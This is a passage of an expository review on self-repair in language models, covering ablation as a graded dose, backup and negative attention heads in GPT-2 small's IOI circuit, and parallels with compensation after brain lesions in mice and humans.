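Ahmad and colleagues argue that these are all cases of one pattern, and that researchers mistook it for a reaction to damage because of how they ablate. An ordinary ablation compares a model with and without a component. These two measurements can't show whether a later component switches on after damage or always responds in proportion to its input, so Ahmad and colleagues changed the strength of a signal in steps.

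Ahmad and colleagues had four instruction-tuned models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, judge whether factual statements were true. Each true statement had a false counterpart that differed only in the fact it asserted, such as a different capital for the same country. In each model, one or two neurons, which the researchers call the core, accounted for 53–57% of the total effect on the verdict.

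Let a be a core neuron's activation on one statement and a′ its activation on the partner. With m for the midpoint between them and Δ for a′ − a, setting the neuron to any value v delivers the dose

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron at its normal value, and a dose of −1 gives it the value from the partner statement. A dose of 0 puts it halfway between the two, so its value is the same for the true statement and the false one.

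Suppose the neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so m is 4 and Δ is −4. If its average over many statements is 4, mean ablation delivers a dose of 0. Zero ablation delivers 2 × 4 / (−4) = −2, which reverses and exaggerates the signal instead of deleting it. For another pair, with activations of 4.5 and 3.5, zero ablation delivers a dose of −8. The same procedure therefore delivers very different doses to the two pairs, which could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found in self-repair on ordinary text. With resampling, the dose also depends on which text supplies the replacement activation.

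Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much various later parts of the model supported the correct verdict at each dose. These parts, which they call directions, were mostly single neurons, along with narrow slices of attention heads and MLPs. They propose that each direction's contribution follows an affine law, meaning a straight line that need not pass through zero:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The baseline, *own*, is the direction's contribution at a dose of 0, and the slope γ is fixed. A direction with a negative slope is a counterweight, because it contributes more as the core's signal falls. A direction with a positive slope is a relay, which passes on the core's signal.

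One neuron in Gemma-2-9B has a baseline of about −0.22 and a slope of about −0.73, averaged over true and false statements. At the normal dose it contributes −0.95, so it opposes the correct verdict. Its contribution rises to −0.22 at a dose of 0 and to +0.51 at −1. The neuron opposes the core throughout, and its contribution supports the correct verdict at −1 because the core favours the wrong one at that dose. The change of sign is therefore not a switch to repairing the verdict.

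The core's output could reach 81 of the directions tested, and 68 of these had slopes reliably different from zero. Of the 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. This ratio may not hold elsewhere, because Ahmad and colleagues chose directions whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood. They describe the 68 as following the affine law, but they tested only the slope. The test therefore shows that these directions respond to the dose, not that a straight line describes each of them well.

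Ahmad and colleagues tested the straight line by fitting it at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and then predicting the contributions at ½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of a direction's range, and the lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model. But joining the nearest measured points, without assuming any law, gave better predictions, and so did a quadratic curve. The results therefore support a smooth and nearly straight response, but not a straight line in particular. Larger doses could not show whether the response is exactly straight, because the responses level off beyond −1.

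Whether the response has a threshold matters more to the by-product view than whether it is exactly linear. The response of a component that switched on only after serious damage would stay level at first and then rise. Most of these directions changed gradually, at doses where the core neuron's value was within its natural range for the pair, so the effect doesn't require an abnormal activation. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that a component that is almost inactive in the intact model and becomes active only under ablation would not fit their account, and they do not rule out such components in other settings.

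They could also partly predict the response from the weights, without running the model. For each direction, they calculated how closely the vector the core writes matches the vectors the direction uses to read the residual stream. The rank correlation between this match and the size of the slope ranged from 0.55 in Llama to 0.82 in Gemma, which suggests the connection exists before any ablation. The match predicts only which slopes will be large, not their exact values or signs. It also correlates about as strongly with the direction's effect in the intact model, so it may not be specific to compensation.

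The main limitation is that almost all of this evidence comes from one task, in which the result is judged from a single token. The exception is a smaller test on the IOI circuit.

### Why the estimates for normalisation differ

Ahmad and colleagues also report that renormalisation explains at most 4.5% of the response. This figure and the estimate of about 30% measure different things, so they don't necessarily contradict each other.

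Rushing and Nanda compared the effect of rescaling on the correct token's whole logit with the direct effect of the ablated head. Ahmad and colleagues instead took one later neuron in each of three models. They calculated how much rescaling alone would change its contribution and compared this with the observed change.

A 2% rescaling can be large relative to a head's direct effect but negligible relative to a neuron's contribution. It raises a logit of 10 by 0.2, which is 40% of a direct effect of 0.5, but it changes a neuron's contribution of −1 only to −1.02. If that contribution actually rose to +0.5, rescaling explains none of the rise. Rescaling can't make a negative contribution positive, because the divisor is always positive.

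The 4.5% figure was the largest of 12 results and came from a dose of −7, far outside the natural range. The largest result within that range was 0.6%. In half of the 12 cases, rescaling would have moved the contribution in the wrong direction.

The interventions also differed. Replacing a head's output with an unrelated one usually shrinks the residual stream, but giving a neuron the value it had on the opposite statement may not. At large doses the swap can add more than it removes, and in Gemma and Qwen the stream grew on true statements. Ahmad and colleagues say that their result does not apply to experiments that delete a component, and that such experiments still need to control for normalisation.

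### What the view implies about specialists

If these mechanisms explained all self-repair, self-repair would not be evidence for or against specialists. Suppose only one head in a model can copy names. Removing that head shrinks the divisor, and the components that were suppressing the name suppress it less. The name's logit then falls by less than the head's direct effect, even though nothing left in the model can copy a name. A model without specialists could show the same pattern, because its components would also share a divisor and could erase one another's output.

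The measure can be misleading, as the anti-erasure example shows. By the formula, 70% of the head's effect was repaired, but the head and the neuron together had contributed only 0.3x, and all of that is lost. The loss looks small only when compared with x, and the intact model never added the full x to the final logit.

Rushing and Nanda say that their results do not show that all self-repair is a by-product of the intervention. They recommend reducing such by-products by, for example, avoiding zero ablation or holding the divisor fixed. Researchers can also examine what each later component does after an ablation, instead of only measuring how much of the output remains.

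### Negative heads as specialists

One objection to the by-product view is that some of the supposed by-products come from a division of labour, in which some heads copy words and others restrain the copying. Restraining copying is head 10.7's main role on ordinary text, not just on IOI sentences. Most heads in GPT-2 small make the model's predictions more certain, but 10.7 makes them less certain. Removing its direct effect changes the model from overconfident to underconfident.

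This is a good reason to regard head 10.7 as a specialist, but it doesn't make self-repair strong evidence for specialists. The researchers established the head's role from its weights and its behaviour in the intact model. Its response to the loss of the name movers follows from that role, and would have been hard to interpret without knowing the role first.

The status of the erasing neurons is less clear. Rushing and Nanda suggest that they may be related to suppression neurons, which other researchers have found to lower the probabilities of particular groups of related tokens. If so, each erasing neuron may have its own narrow function, which would explain why different neurons help on different texts.

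### The part that these mechanisms leave unexplained

A stronger objection is that rescaling and suppression often account for only part of the repair. When Gupta and colleagues removed the ten most important retrieval heads from GPT-2 XL, the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits of the difference between the two names. Of this, 0.32 came from weaker suppression, about 0.14 from normalisation, and the remaining 0.51 from changes in other heads and MLPs.

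They made the same calculation for their Pythia experiment, which removed about 0.8 logits from each model. The table shows how much each source restored. Negative values are changes that made the loss worse, and some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Pythia model | Two suppression heads | Other heads | MLPs | Normalisation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
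| 1B | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 | 1.02 |
| 1.4B | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.78 |
| 2.8B | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| 6.9B | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| 12B | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.27 |

The by-product view fits the results for Pythia-410M, where suppression and normalisation account for about four fifths of the repair. It fits the 1B and 1.4B models poorly, because nearly all of their repair comes from other heads. However, these figures are net changes, and Gupta and colleagues selected two suppression heads in each model, so the "other heads" may include more that normally lower the right name's logit.

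The sources of repair can also compensate for one another. In Pythia-1B, a single head provided most of the helpful response. Holding that head at its normal output increased the loss by only 0.10 logits, but holding the two suppression heads as well increased it by 1.04, which cancelled the repair completely. The suppression heads had apparently made up for most of the missing response, although the table shows that they contributed nothing useful when every head was free to respond. Measuring each head's contribution therefore doesn't show how much repair would remain without a given mechanism.

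In GPT-2 small, the remainder includes the backup name movers, which copy the right name more after the knockout. This looks much more like taking over a job than a smaller divisor or weaker suppression does. Gong and colleagues found that the backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance when the divisors were held fixed, so rescaling is not the main cause.

It is less clear what the backups respond to. *Copy Suppression* edited the signal from the name movers and head 10.7 to later heads, removing the part that directly raises the right name's logit. This made little difference to most backup heads, so something else in the signal must normally restrain them. Until someone identifies it, proponents of the by-product view can't treat the backups as another case of copy suppression, but the backups might still be following a fixed rule that also operates in the intact model.

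## Are backup heads recruited, or already at work?

Two 2026 studies of GPT-2 small describe its backup heads in nearly opposite ways. Gong and colleagues say the backups are dormant while the name movers are working and become active when the name movers are removed. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the name movers already influence the later heads in the intact model, and that ablation doesn't recruit any heads but merely releases that influence.

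Backup heads could be specialized as spares that do nothing until the name movers fail, or they could be more like members of a team, copying names all the time and copying more when the other heads copy less.

### Conditional co-ablation

Removing heads one at a time from an intact model can't reveal a dormant backup. Its removal changes nothing, but neither does the removal of a head that is irrelevant to the task. Gong and colleagues prove this with a small example. Let q be 1 when the primary heads are present and 0 when they are gone, and let b be the backup's activity, which is 1 unless someone ablates it. Suppose the right answer's logit contains the term

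q + (1 − q)b

The term is 1 when the primary heads are present, whatever the value of b. When they are absent, it is 1 if the backup is present and 0 if it isn't.

Their method, conditional co-ablation, therefore ablates every candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the primary heads. It ranks the heads by

growth = V(u, primaries removed) − V(u, intact)

where V measures how much ablating head u changes the logits. More precisely, V is the variance of the changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by the probability that the intact model gives it. Raising every logit by the same amount counts as no change, because it leaves the predictions as they were. The subtraction removes whatever importance the head already had.

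One test of conditional co-ablation zero-ablated the three name movers in GPT-2 small, ranked the other 141 heads by how much their effects grew, and compared the ranking with the eight backups that Wang and colleagues had listed. The ranking was scored by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is chance. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941, compared with 0.603 for ranking heads by their effect in the intact model and 0.758 for ranking them by their effect after the removal, without subtracting the intact effect. However, only four of the eight highest-ranked heads were known backups.

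The result depends on removing the name movers specifically. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to task performance and overall effect on the logits. Removing these sets instead gave an average score of about 0.40, slightly worse than chance. Holding the normalisation divisors at their values from the intact model even raised the score to 0.983, because it reduced the growth of other heads more than that of the backups.

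The test is partly circular, because Wang and colleagues chose the eight backups by their effect after a knockout, and a method that also looks at effects after a knockout should tend to find them. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list without knocking out any heads. It contains heads that attend to the right name and copy what they attend to, but contribute little to the answer. They found five, of which three were on the original list and two (11.1 and 11.6) were new. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this list.

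### Evidence that the backups respond

Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 0.28. Removing them together with the eight backups lowered it by 1.30, which is 1.9 times the sum of the 11 heads' individual effects. The backups therefore contributed 1.02 without the name movers, compared with 0.30 in the intact model.

This growth doesn't prove that the backups did anything new. In the example with q and b, the backup's activity is 1 before and after the primary heads disappear, and only the effect of that activity changes. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, found a related effect in GPT-2 small. They measured what a head's normal output is worth in two ways: by replacing it during an ordinary run, and by inserting it into a run on a sentence with different names. The difference between the two is the interaction:

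interaction = loss from replacing the output − gain from inserting it

The same output from a backup head had less effect when the rest of the model was already producing the answer. A backup head can therefore become more important without changing its output.

Gong and colleagues also have evidence that the backups' outputs change. When the name movers were removed, the combined direct effect of the eight backups nearly tripled, with head 10.6 rising from 0.07 to 0.21. To test whether this change mattered, they removed the name movers and held the backups' outputs at their values from the intact model. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, for a total loss of about 0.85 instead of 0.28.

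The other 133 heads, which include the two negative heads, also responded. Their combined direct effect rose from −0.77 to 0.39, a slightly larger gain than that of the backups. Fixing the outputs of some other sets of eight heads also did more damage than fixing those of the backups, up to 1.97 logits. The eight listed heads are clearly part of the response, but they don't do all of the repair.

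Evidence from outside this circuit is much weaker. The correlation between predicted and measured repair averaged only 0.12 across four kinds of head. It was about 0.20 for name movers and induction heads, 0.07 for S-inhibition heads and 0.03 for duplicate token heads. Gong and colleagues also removed the four strongest induction heads in each of eight other models, together with ten heads that their method selected. In every model, this did more damage than removing ten random heads. In three of the eight, however, simply removing the ten next-strongest induction heads did even more damage.

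### The slopes of heads in the IOI circuit

Ahmad and colleagues tested whether their affine law also applies to the IOI circuit. Under this law, a component's contribution changes linearly as an earlier signal weakens. They used 300 pairs of sentences in which the two names had swapped places. In each sentence, they moved the outputs of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in steps towards the heads' outputs for the partner sentence. At a dose of 1, both heads behave normally. At 0 they favour neither name, and at −1 they favour the wrong one.

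The researchers counted ten heads in the published circuit that come late enough to respond. Seven of them followed the law, all with negative slopes, so they supported the right name more as the two name movers supported it less. The steepest slope by far was −0.886, for the negative head 10.7. The other negative head, 11.10, had a curved response that became nearly straight when the researchers also controlled 10.7, so it seems to receive the name movers' signal largely through 10.7.

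Their list of backups includes head 11.6, which is not among the original eight that Wang and colleagues chose, although Gong and colleagues also identified it as a likely backup. The table shows the results for the original eight.

| Backup head | Behaviour before the knockout | Slope | Follows the law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | Resembles a name mover | – | Too early to respond |
| 9.7 | Attends to the second "John" | – | Too early to respond |
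| 10.1 | Resembles a name mover | −0.004 | No clear slope |
| 10.6 | Resembles a name mover | −0.012 | No clear slope |
| 10.10 | Resembles a name mover | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.2 | Copies both names equally | −0.084 | Yes |
| 11.2 | Favours the first "John" | −0.127 | Yes |
| 11.9 | Copies both names equally | −0.018 | Yes |

Only four of the original eight backups therefore support the claim directly. The two heads with the steepest slopes did not behave like name movers beforehand, and two of the four heads that already behaved that way have no clear slope.

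These classifications also depend somewhat on how the analysis is done. When Ahmad and colleagues repeated it with the reference convention they had used for factual statements, all ten heads qualified, though the lines predicted new doses less well. When they instead left out the measurements at the normal dose, two of the late heads stopped qualifying and head 8.10, which runs before the name movers, started to. Whether heads 10.1 and 10.6 narrowly fit or narrowly miss the law therefore shouldn't be given much weight.

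### Does a negative slope rule out a backup?

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the reported backup is the release of a coupling that was already active. In one sense this must be true, because ablation doesn't change the weights, so every response follows a rule the network already contained. This would hold even for a head that stayed inactive until the name movers failed completely. The substantive questions are whether the backup heads contribute in the intact model, and whether their contribution rises gradually or only after some threshold.

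A negative slope answers neither question in the way that the word "counterweight" suggests. Suppose a head's contribution to the right name is

0.3 − 0.1 × dose

This head contributes 0.2 at the normal dose and 0.3 when the name movers favour neither name. Its slope is negative, but it helps in the intact model and helps more when the name movers don't, so most people would be willing to call it a backup.

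The backups as a group seem to be already at work in the intact model. Their combined direct effect there was 0.57 in favour of the right name, and removing them did about as much harm as removing the three name movers. Unlike head 10.7, they don't oppose the answer as a group. A negative slope can't distinguish a backup from a primary head either, because head 10.0, one of the three name movers, has a slope of −0.055, which is steeper than those of backups 10.10 and 11.9.

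The best evidence for a gradual response comes from Gong and colleagues, although they describe the backup heads as dormant, which suggests a switch. They reduced the outputs of all three name movers in steps and measured how much ablating a single backup then hurt performance.

| Share of the name movers' output removed | Average cost of ablating one backup (logits) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.047 |
| 25% | 0.062 |
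| 50% | 0.076 |
| 75% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 0.104 |

The damage rose by almost the same amount at each step, and did not rise for random heads. The results show no sign of a threshold, although an average over eight heads could hide individual heads that switch on at different points. Vaidyanathan and colleagues likewise found, in six IOI heads with different roles, that the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the size of the change.

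The eight heads seem to be both already at work and backups. They make a modest contribution in the intact model, so "dormant" is too strong for the group. Their contribution grows steadily as the name movers' contribution shrinks, and the model loses about three times as much when the backups can't respond, so the claim that nothing takes over is also too strong.

### How name movers steer the backups' attention

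*Copy Suppression* offers an explanation of how the name movers hold back the backup heads. Its researchers used the weights alone, without ablating anything. They calculated a name mover's output when it copies a given name, used that output as a later head's query, and compared the query with the keys of 141 names. The copied name should rank near the top if the later head attends to it, and near the bottom if the head attends away from it.

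The negative heads attended to the copied name and the backup heads avoided it, so the name movers normally turn the backups' attention away from the right name. This happens in every ordinary run of the model, which supports the idea that the backups are always coupled to the name movers. But the coupling reduces how much the backups copy names, so removing it makes them do more of what the name movers do.

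The eight backups are only partly restrained in the intact model, where they already put an average of 19% of their attention on the right name, compared with 3% for other heads. Gong and colleagues could identify the backups from this measure alone with a score of 0.96.

Ahmad and colleagues found a similar route by a different method. For the ten late heads in their IOI test, they compared the direction in which the name movers write with the directions each head reads for its queries, keys and values. Heads whose query directions matched more closely had steeper slopes (a rank correlation of 0.82), while the key and value matches had no clear relation to slope. Queries determine where a head attends, so this result would be expected if the name movers act on later heads by redirecting their attention. However, the correlation is only supporting evidence because it comes from just ten heads.

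What the backups detect in the name movers' output is still unknown. *Copy Suppression* added head 9.9's output, at varying strengths, to the input from which later heads form their queries. This made the negative heads attend more to the correct name, even when only the part of the output that directly raises that name's logit was added. Adding this part alone was expected to lower the backups' attention to the name but did not, which fits the earlier finding that removing it made little difference to most backups.

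### Why the two studies differ on head 10.6

Gong and colleagues use head 10.6 as their example of a dormant backup, and its direct effect tripled when they removed the name movers. In the experiment by Ahmad and colleagues, the same head hardly responded. The results also differ for the backups as a group. Based on the summed slopes of the six backups that can respond, lowering the dose from normal to 0 should raise their contribution by about 0.26 logits. Removing the name movers raised the direct effect of all eight by 1.11. This is about four times as large, a gap that is hard to dismiss even though the two studies measure contributions differently and the numbers are not strictly comparable.

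Gong and colleagues removed three heads, while Ahmad and colleagues altered only two, leaving out head 10.0. This difference can't explain the result for head 10.6, because 10.0 and 10.6 are in the same layer, so 10.6 never receives the output of 10.0.

The kind of intervention is a more likely reason. Swapping names changes which name the name movers promote but preserves what their outputs share across the two sentences. Part of that shared output, perhaps a signal that the answer has already been copied, may suppress head 10.6. If so, swapping names would leave the suppression in place at every dose, while zero ablation would remove it along with everything else. This would also fit the finding that the backups don't respond mainly to the part of the output that raises the name's logit.

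The original knockout experiment complicates this explanation. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, which they say preserves constant information, such as the fact that a head is outputting a name, and the backups still took over. So a general signal that some name has been copied is probably not all that holds the backups back. The restraint could be a more specific signal, such as one indicating that the model has found the only name that isn't repeated. Wang and colleagues computed their averages from sentences with three different names, where no name fits that description, so the averages should lack this signal.

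If this is right, it limits the claim that every ablation is a dose. Any replacement value for a neuron's activation corresponds to some dose, because the activation is a single number. But a head's output is a vector, and a vector of zeros or averages usually won't lie on the line between the head's outputs for the two sentences, so the dose describes only part of what the ablation changed.

### An experiment to separate the readings

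Researchers could settle much of this by weakening heads 9.6 and 9.9 in small steps, once by shrinking their outputs towards zero and once by moving them towards the outputs for the swapped names. At each step they would record every backup's attention to the right name and its direct effect, keeping the final divisor fixed. They would need to examine each backup separately, on individual sentences, because averaging abrupt switches can produce a smooth line.

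A true reserve head would contribute almost nothing until the name movers had lost enough of their signal, and then its contribution would rise. A head already at work would contribute from the start, and its contribution would change with the first reduction in that signal. If head 10.6 responded when the name movers' outputs shrank but not when the names were swapped, something common to the original and swapped sentences must be suppressing it.

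The experiment should also separate a change in a backup head's output from a change in the effect of the same output. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that altering one head at a time generally can't do this. Their solution is to alter the earlier head and then measure the effect of two fixed outputs of the later one. When they applied it to S-inhibition heads and a name mover, the effect of the name mover's output changed by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. They did not test the link between name movers and backups. If that link behaved similarly, nearly all of the increase in a backup's contribution would come from changes in its output.

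A standing restraint could also be tested without ablation. The name movers' contribution varies from one sentence to another, and if there is a standing restraint, the backups should contribute more on sentences where the name movers contribute less, provided the sentences are otherwise similar. Gong and colleagues found that the size of the backups' outputs is correlated with that of the name movers' outputs, strongly enough to identify most of the backups in the intact model. But they used the absolute value of the correlation, which doesn't show whether the backups' outputs grew or shrank when those of the name movers grew.

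## Do brains compensate in the same way?

Most people who lose an ability after a stroke regain some of it. This is the most familiar case of a brain compensating for damage, but it takes weeks to years, and the brain's connections change during that time. A language model responds to an ablation within a single forward pass, while its weights stay fixed. A closer counterpart would be compensation that occurs before the brain has had time to learn, which neuroscientists can look for by briefly switching off healthy tissue.

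### Recovery over days, months and years

In most people, language depends more on the left hemisphere than on the right. *A unified neurocomputational bilateral model of spoken language production in healthy participants* cites a survey in which 151 of 307 patients with a left-hemisphere stroke had trouble repeating words, compared with 5 of 93 patients with a right-hemisphere stroke. The paper's neural network has a left pathway of 60 units and a right pathway of 30. Although the left pathway dominates in the model, 30 units are enough to learn the speech task, so the right pathway could learn it without the left.

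*fMRI informed voxel-based lesion analysis to identify lesions associated with right-hemispheric activation* lists three ways that aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, can improve: surviving language tissue on the left does more, matching areas on the right contribute, or general-purpose networks become more involved. The first has the most consistent support. For example, *Etiology of language network changes during recovery of aphasia after stroke* found that patients' language improved over the first year as activity rose in the left posterior inferior temporal gyrus. But the study of right-hemispheric activation found that in patients with damage to the extreme capsule, a left-hemisphere fibre bundle, activity rose in the right supplementary motor area and comprehension improved with it. The researchers interpret this as general-purpose compensation. If they are right, a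 function can partly return without a second region specialised for it.

Relearning within a damaged system is different from switching to another system. *Simulating lesion-dependent functional recovery mechanisms* (Sajid, Holmes and colleagues, 2021) illustrates switching with reading aloud. A reader can recognise "mint" as a whole word or sound it out from its letters, so someone who can no longer recognise whole words may still read it correctly. The two methods overlap only in part, because sounding out gives the wrong pronunciation for a word like "yacht".

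Sajid and colleagues simulated both kinds of recovery. Their artificial subject hears one of five words and has to repeat it, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. It has a preferred system and a less precise alternative, and it finds out after each attempt whether it was right. They damaged these systems in different ways and ran 1,000 trials for each type of damage.

| Damage | Able to relearn? | Words repeated correctly |
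|---|---|---|
| None | No | 100% |
| Preferred system disconnected | No | 54% |
| Preferred system disconnected, alternative also damaged | Yes | 29% |
| Both systems partly damaged | No | About 43% |

When the preferred system was disconnected, performance fell sharply in the first 50 trials and then partly recovered, as the errors led the subject to rely on the alternative. When both systems were partly damaged, the subject did better at first but never improved, because it could not work out which system to use. The subject therefore needed not only a substitute but also a way to select it, which it did by trial and error. A language model predicting one token gets no such feedback, so if a backup head takes over, the cue for it to do so must already be in the residual stream.

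The simulation cannot show that real brains have such alternatives, because Sajid and colleagues built one into it. In *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience*, de Wit and Matheson (2022) question the common view that intact tissue takes on the lost function. If the tissue switches to the new function, its old one should suffer, yet they know of hardly any reports of patients losing one ability as they regain another. If it performs both, it must have had spare capacity before, which would be odd for tissue that needs so much energy. They regard recovery as a prime example of degeneracy and doubt that brain areas have fixed functions at all.

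An experiment on mice shows more directly what happens in the substitute tissue. In *Interhemispherically dynamic representation of an eye movement-related activity in mouse frontal cortex*, Sato, Itokazu and colleagues (2019) trained mice to move their eyes towards a light. A small area of frontal cortex in each hemisphere mainly controls movements towards the opposite side. The researchers used optogenetics, which controls genetically modified neurons with light, to silence this area in one hemisphere for a second at a time. On the first day, eight mice made the affected movement within that second on only 7.1% of trials, compared with 40.4% without silencing. After about six days of repeated silencing, they made it on 44.5% of trials with silencing and 52.7% without, a difference that was no longer statistically significant.

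Sato and colleagues also followed 415 neurons in the other hemisphere of six mice. The number that preferred the affected movement rose from 18 to 69, while the number that preferred the hemisphere's usual direction fell from 78 to 40. Mice that had the same training without silencing showed no shift towards the affected movement. The tissue seems to have switched functions, although the counts don't show whether the hemisphere became worse at its old one. The change took days of practice, so it shows what the tissue could learn to do rather than what it could do at the start.

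The speed of the damage matters too. Frisch (2014), in *How cognitive neuroscience could be more biological*, notes that slow-growing brain tumours can reach several centimetres and still be discovered because of seizures rather than any loss of ability. Functions may move elsewhere in the brain as the tumour grows and then survive its removal. The same amount of damage could therefore have very different effects depending on how long the brain had to adapt, whereas an ablation involves no earlier period of gradual damage in which a model could adapt.

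### Compensation within seconds in mice

The closest match to self-repair comes from an experiment in which compensation took about a second. In *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, 2021), mice felt a pole with their whiskers, waited 1.7 seconds, and then licked left or right depending on where the pole had been. During the wait, neurons in a premotor area of each hemisphere fired differently depending on which way the mouse was about to lick. The researchers recorded from both hemispheres while silencing one for part of the wait.

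The mice still chose correctly on 77.3% of trials with silencing, compared with 83.9% without it, in 79 sessions with 27 mice. Guessing would give 50%, so they kept about four fifths of their advantage over chance. By the end of the wait, the difference in firing between left and right trials had recovered to 2.24 spikes per second, compared with 2.87 on undisturbed trials.

The plan survived because both hemispheres already held it. On undisturbed trials they almost always signalled the same choice, and activity in either one predicted which way the mouse would lick. In many mice, the intact hemisphere kept its signal while the other was silent, without taking on anything new. The eight backup heads in GPT-2 small are partly like this, since they contribute to the answer before the name movers are removed, but they contribute more afterwards.

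However, two parts that carry the same information in normal use can still fail together. In some sessions, silencing the left hemisphere also wiped out the signal in the right, and neither recovered. Chen and colleagues measured each hemisphere's independence by the share of its signal it kept while the other was silent. The more independent the intact hemisphere was, the better the signal and the behaviour recovered. The dependent side was usually the right, which received less direct input from the whiskers used in the task. When they moved the pole to the mouse's other side, the left hemisphere came to depend on the right instead.

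Independence raises a puzzle, because the silenced hemisphere needs input from the intact one to recover. To study this, Chen and colleagues fitted a simple model to undisturbed trials:

next signal = α × own signal + β × other hemisphere's signal

They fitted one value of β for when a hemisphere's own signal was strong and another for when it was weak. The value for strong signals was usually smaller. A hemisphere with a clear plan is therefore influenced little by the other, while one that has lost its plan recovers it from the other. This happens on ordinary trials, without any damage. Ahmad and colleagues similarly claim that ablation in transformers reveals a coupling that was already active.

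Mice do not always compensate immediately either. *Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement* reports that mice need the sensorimotor cortex on the side opposite the reaching paw to carry on reaching for a food pellet. When the researchers silenced it, the mice stopped reaching, and they could start again once the silencing ended. Yet permanent damage to motor cortex does not abolish movement, which *Light Up the Brain* attributes to compensation that develops over time. So an area with no immediate substitute can still be partly replaceable. Previous-token heads may be similar, since Rushing and Nanda had the impression that models do not repair them, but nobody has tested what would happen if training continued without them.

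### Compensation within minutes in people

Transcranial magnetic stimulation sends magnetic pulses through the scalp to disturb a small area of a healthy person's brain. Some patterns of pulses reduce the area's activity for a while after the pulses stop, so researchers can scan the person's brain during a task while this "virtual lesion" lasts.

In *Rapid short-term reorganization in the language network*, Hartwigsen, Bzdok and colleagues (2017) applied such pulses to 15 volunteers. One session targeted the left angular gyrus, which helps process the meaning of words, and another targeted the neighbouring supramarginal gyrus, which helps process their sound. A third session used fake stimulation. The volunteers then heard words and judged either whether each one named something natural or man-made, or whether it had two or three syllables.

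After stimulation of the angular gyrus, judgements of meaning produced less activity there and in other areas that process meaning, but more in areas that normally process sound, including the supramarginal gyrus on both sides. Volunteers whose angular gyrus was more suppressed showed a larger increase in the left supramarginal gyrus. Accuracy did not change, and responses were only slightly slower, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

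In the reverse case, stimulating the supramarginal gyrus slowed judgements of sound and reduced activity in the sound network, but no area became more active, even when the researchers looked for weaker effects. Areas for sound may therefore be able to help with meaning, but not the other way round. Hartwigsen and colleagues also mention the possibility that help depends on how badly the stimulation disrupts the network.

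If the extra activity did help, this is a better example of degeneracy than the mouse experiment. The two premotor hemispheres do much the same job, so they are close to being copies, whereas the supramarginal gyrus normally does something different from the angular gyrus. The supramarginal gyrus would correspond to a backup such as head 10.2, which normally copies both names, rather than to one that already behaves like a name mover.

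But the experiment did not show that the extra activity helped. The researchers write only that it "presumably" restored performance. Like an increase in a head's direct effect on one token, an increase in brain activity shows a response but not what the response achieves. It is weaker evidence in one respect, because a brain scan doesn't show whether more activity in an area pushes the answer in the right direction, whereas a direct effect has a known sign.

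A stimulated brain also has much more time to compensate than a transformer does. The volunteers did the tasks after the stimulation, so their brains could exchange signals many times and perhaps adjust some connections before the scan. In *Impairment of Auditory-Motor Timing and Compensatory Reorganization after Ventral Premotor Cortex Stimulation* (Kornysheva and Schubotz, 2011), 16 volunteers tapped in time with a rhythm after stimulation of the left premotor cortex. Their accuracy fell in the first block of trials afterwards. If compensation needed a block of practice to take effect, it would resemble fast learning more than self-repair.

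Stimulation that has no effect is hard to interpret. When stimulating the right premotor cortex did not disturb two-handed tapping, *Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation over Right PMd Does Not Affect the Stability* suggested that the brain may have compensated, but the area might equally have been unnecessary for the task. Removing an attention head can be just as ambiguous, but researchers can at least measure what the head contributed before they removed it.

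### Second lesions

One way to test whether a substitute supports a recovered function is to remove the substitute too and see whether the function disappears. Removing name mover heads and their backups together follows the same logic.

Sato and colleagues silenced an area in one hemisphere of the brain in four mice. On the first day, the mice made the affected eye movement in time on 10.3% of trials. After about four days this had risen to 55.7%, the same as without silencing. The researchers then silenced the matching area in the other hemisphere as well, and the figure fell to 18.9%.

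Such a test needs a control, because the second area might have been necessary from the start. The control has to establish whether that area became more important after the first loss. Gong and colleagues calculate the same change in importance for attention heads. Sato and colleagues had found earlier that silencing one side had no significant effect on movements towards that side. The second hemisphere was therefore not essential for this movement at first, but became essential during the recovery.

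Work on rats provides the same control within one experiment. *Optogenetically stimulating intact rat corticospinal tract post-stroke restores motor control* studied rats that had regained the ability to grasp after a stroke, partly through nerve fibres from the undamaged hemisphere that had grown towards the affected side. Using light to silence the neurons with these new connections reduced the recovered grasping, but the same light had no effect on rats without a stroke.

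The evidence from humans is more limited. According to *Transcranial brain stimulation (TMS and tDCS) for post-stroke aphasia rehabilitation*, some adults who had recovered well from aphasia after left-hemisphere damage deteriorated again after a later right-hemisphere injury. Right-hemisphere strokes alone seldom impair word repetition, so the right hemisphere had probably become more important for these patients' language. But a second injury could also worsen performance by impairing attention or memory, which many language tests require.

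The cases so far depended on recovery over days or longer, but two experiments concern immediate compensation. Chen and colleagues silenced the premotor cortex in both hemispheres of the mice early in the wait, and the signal for the coming choice disappeared from both. Hartwigsen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people made judgements of meaning. The angular gyrus could make up for a disturbed frontal area unless the angular gyrus was disturbed too. These two experiments are the best counterparts of joint ablation because neither left time for slow relearning.

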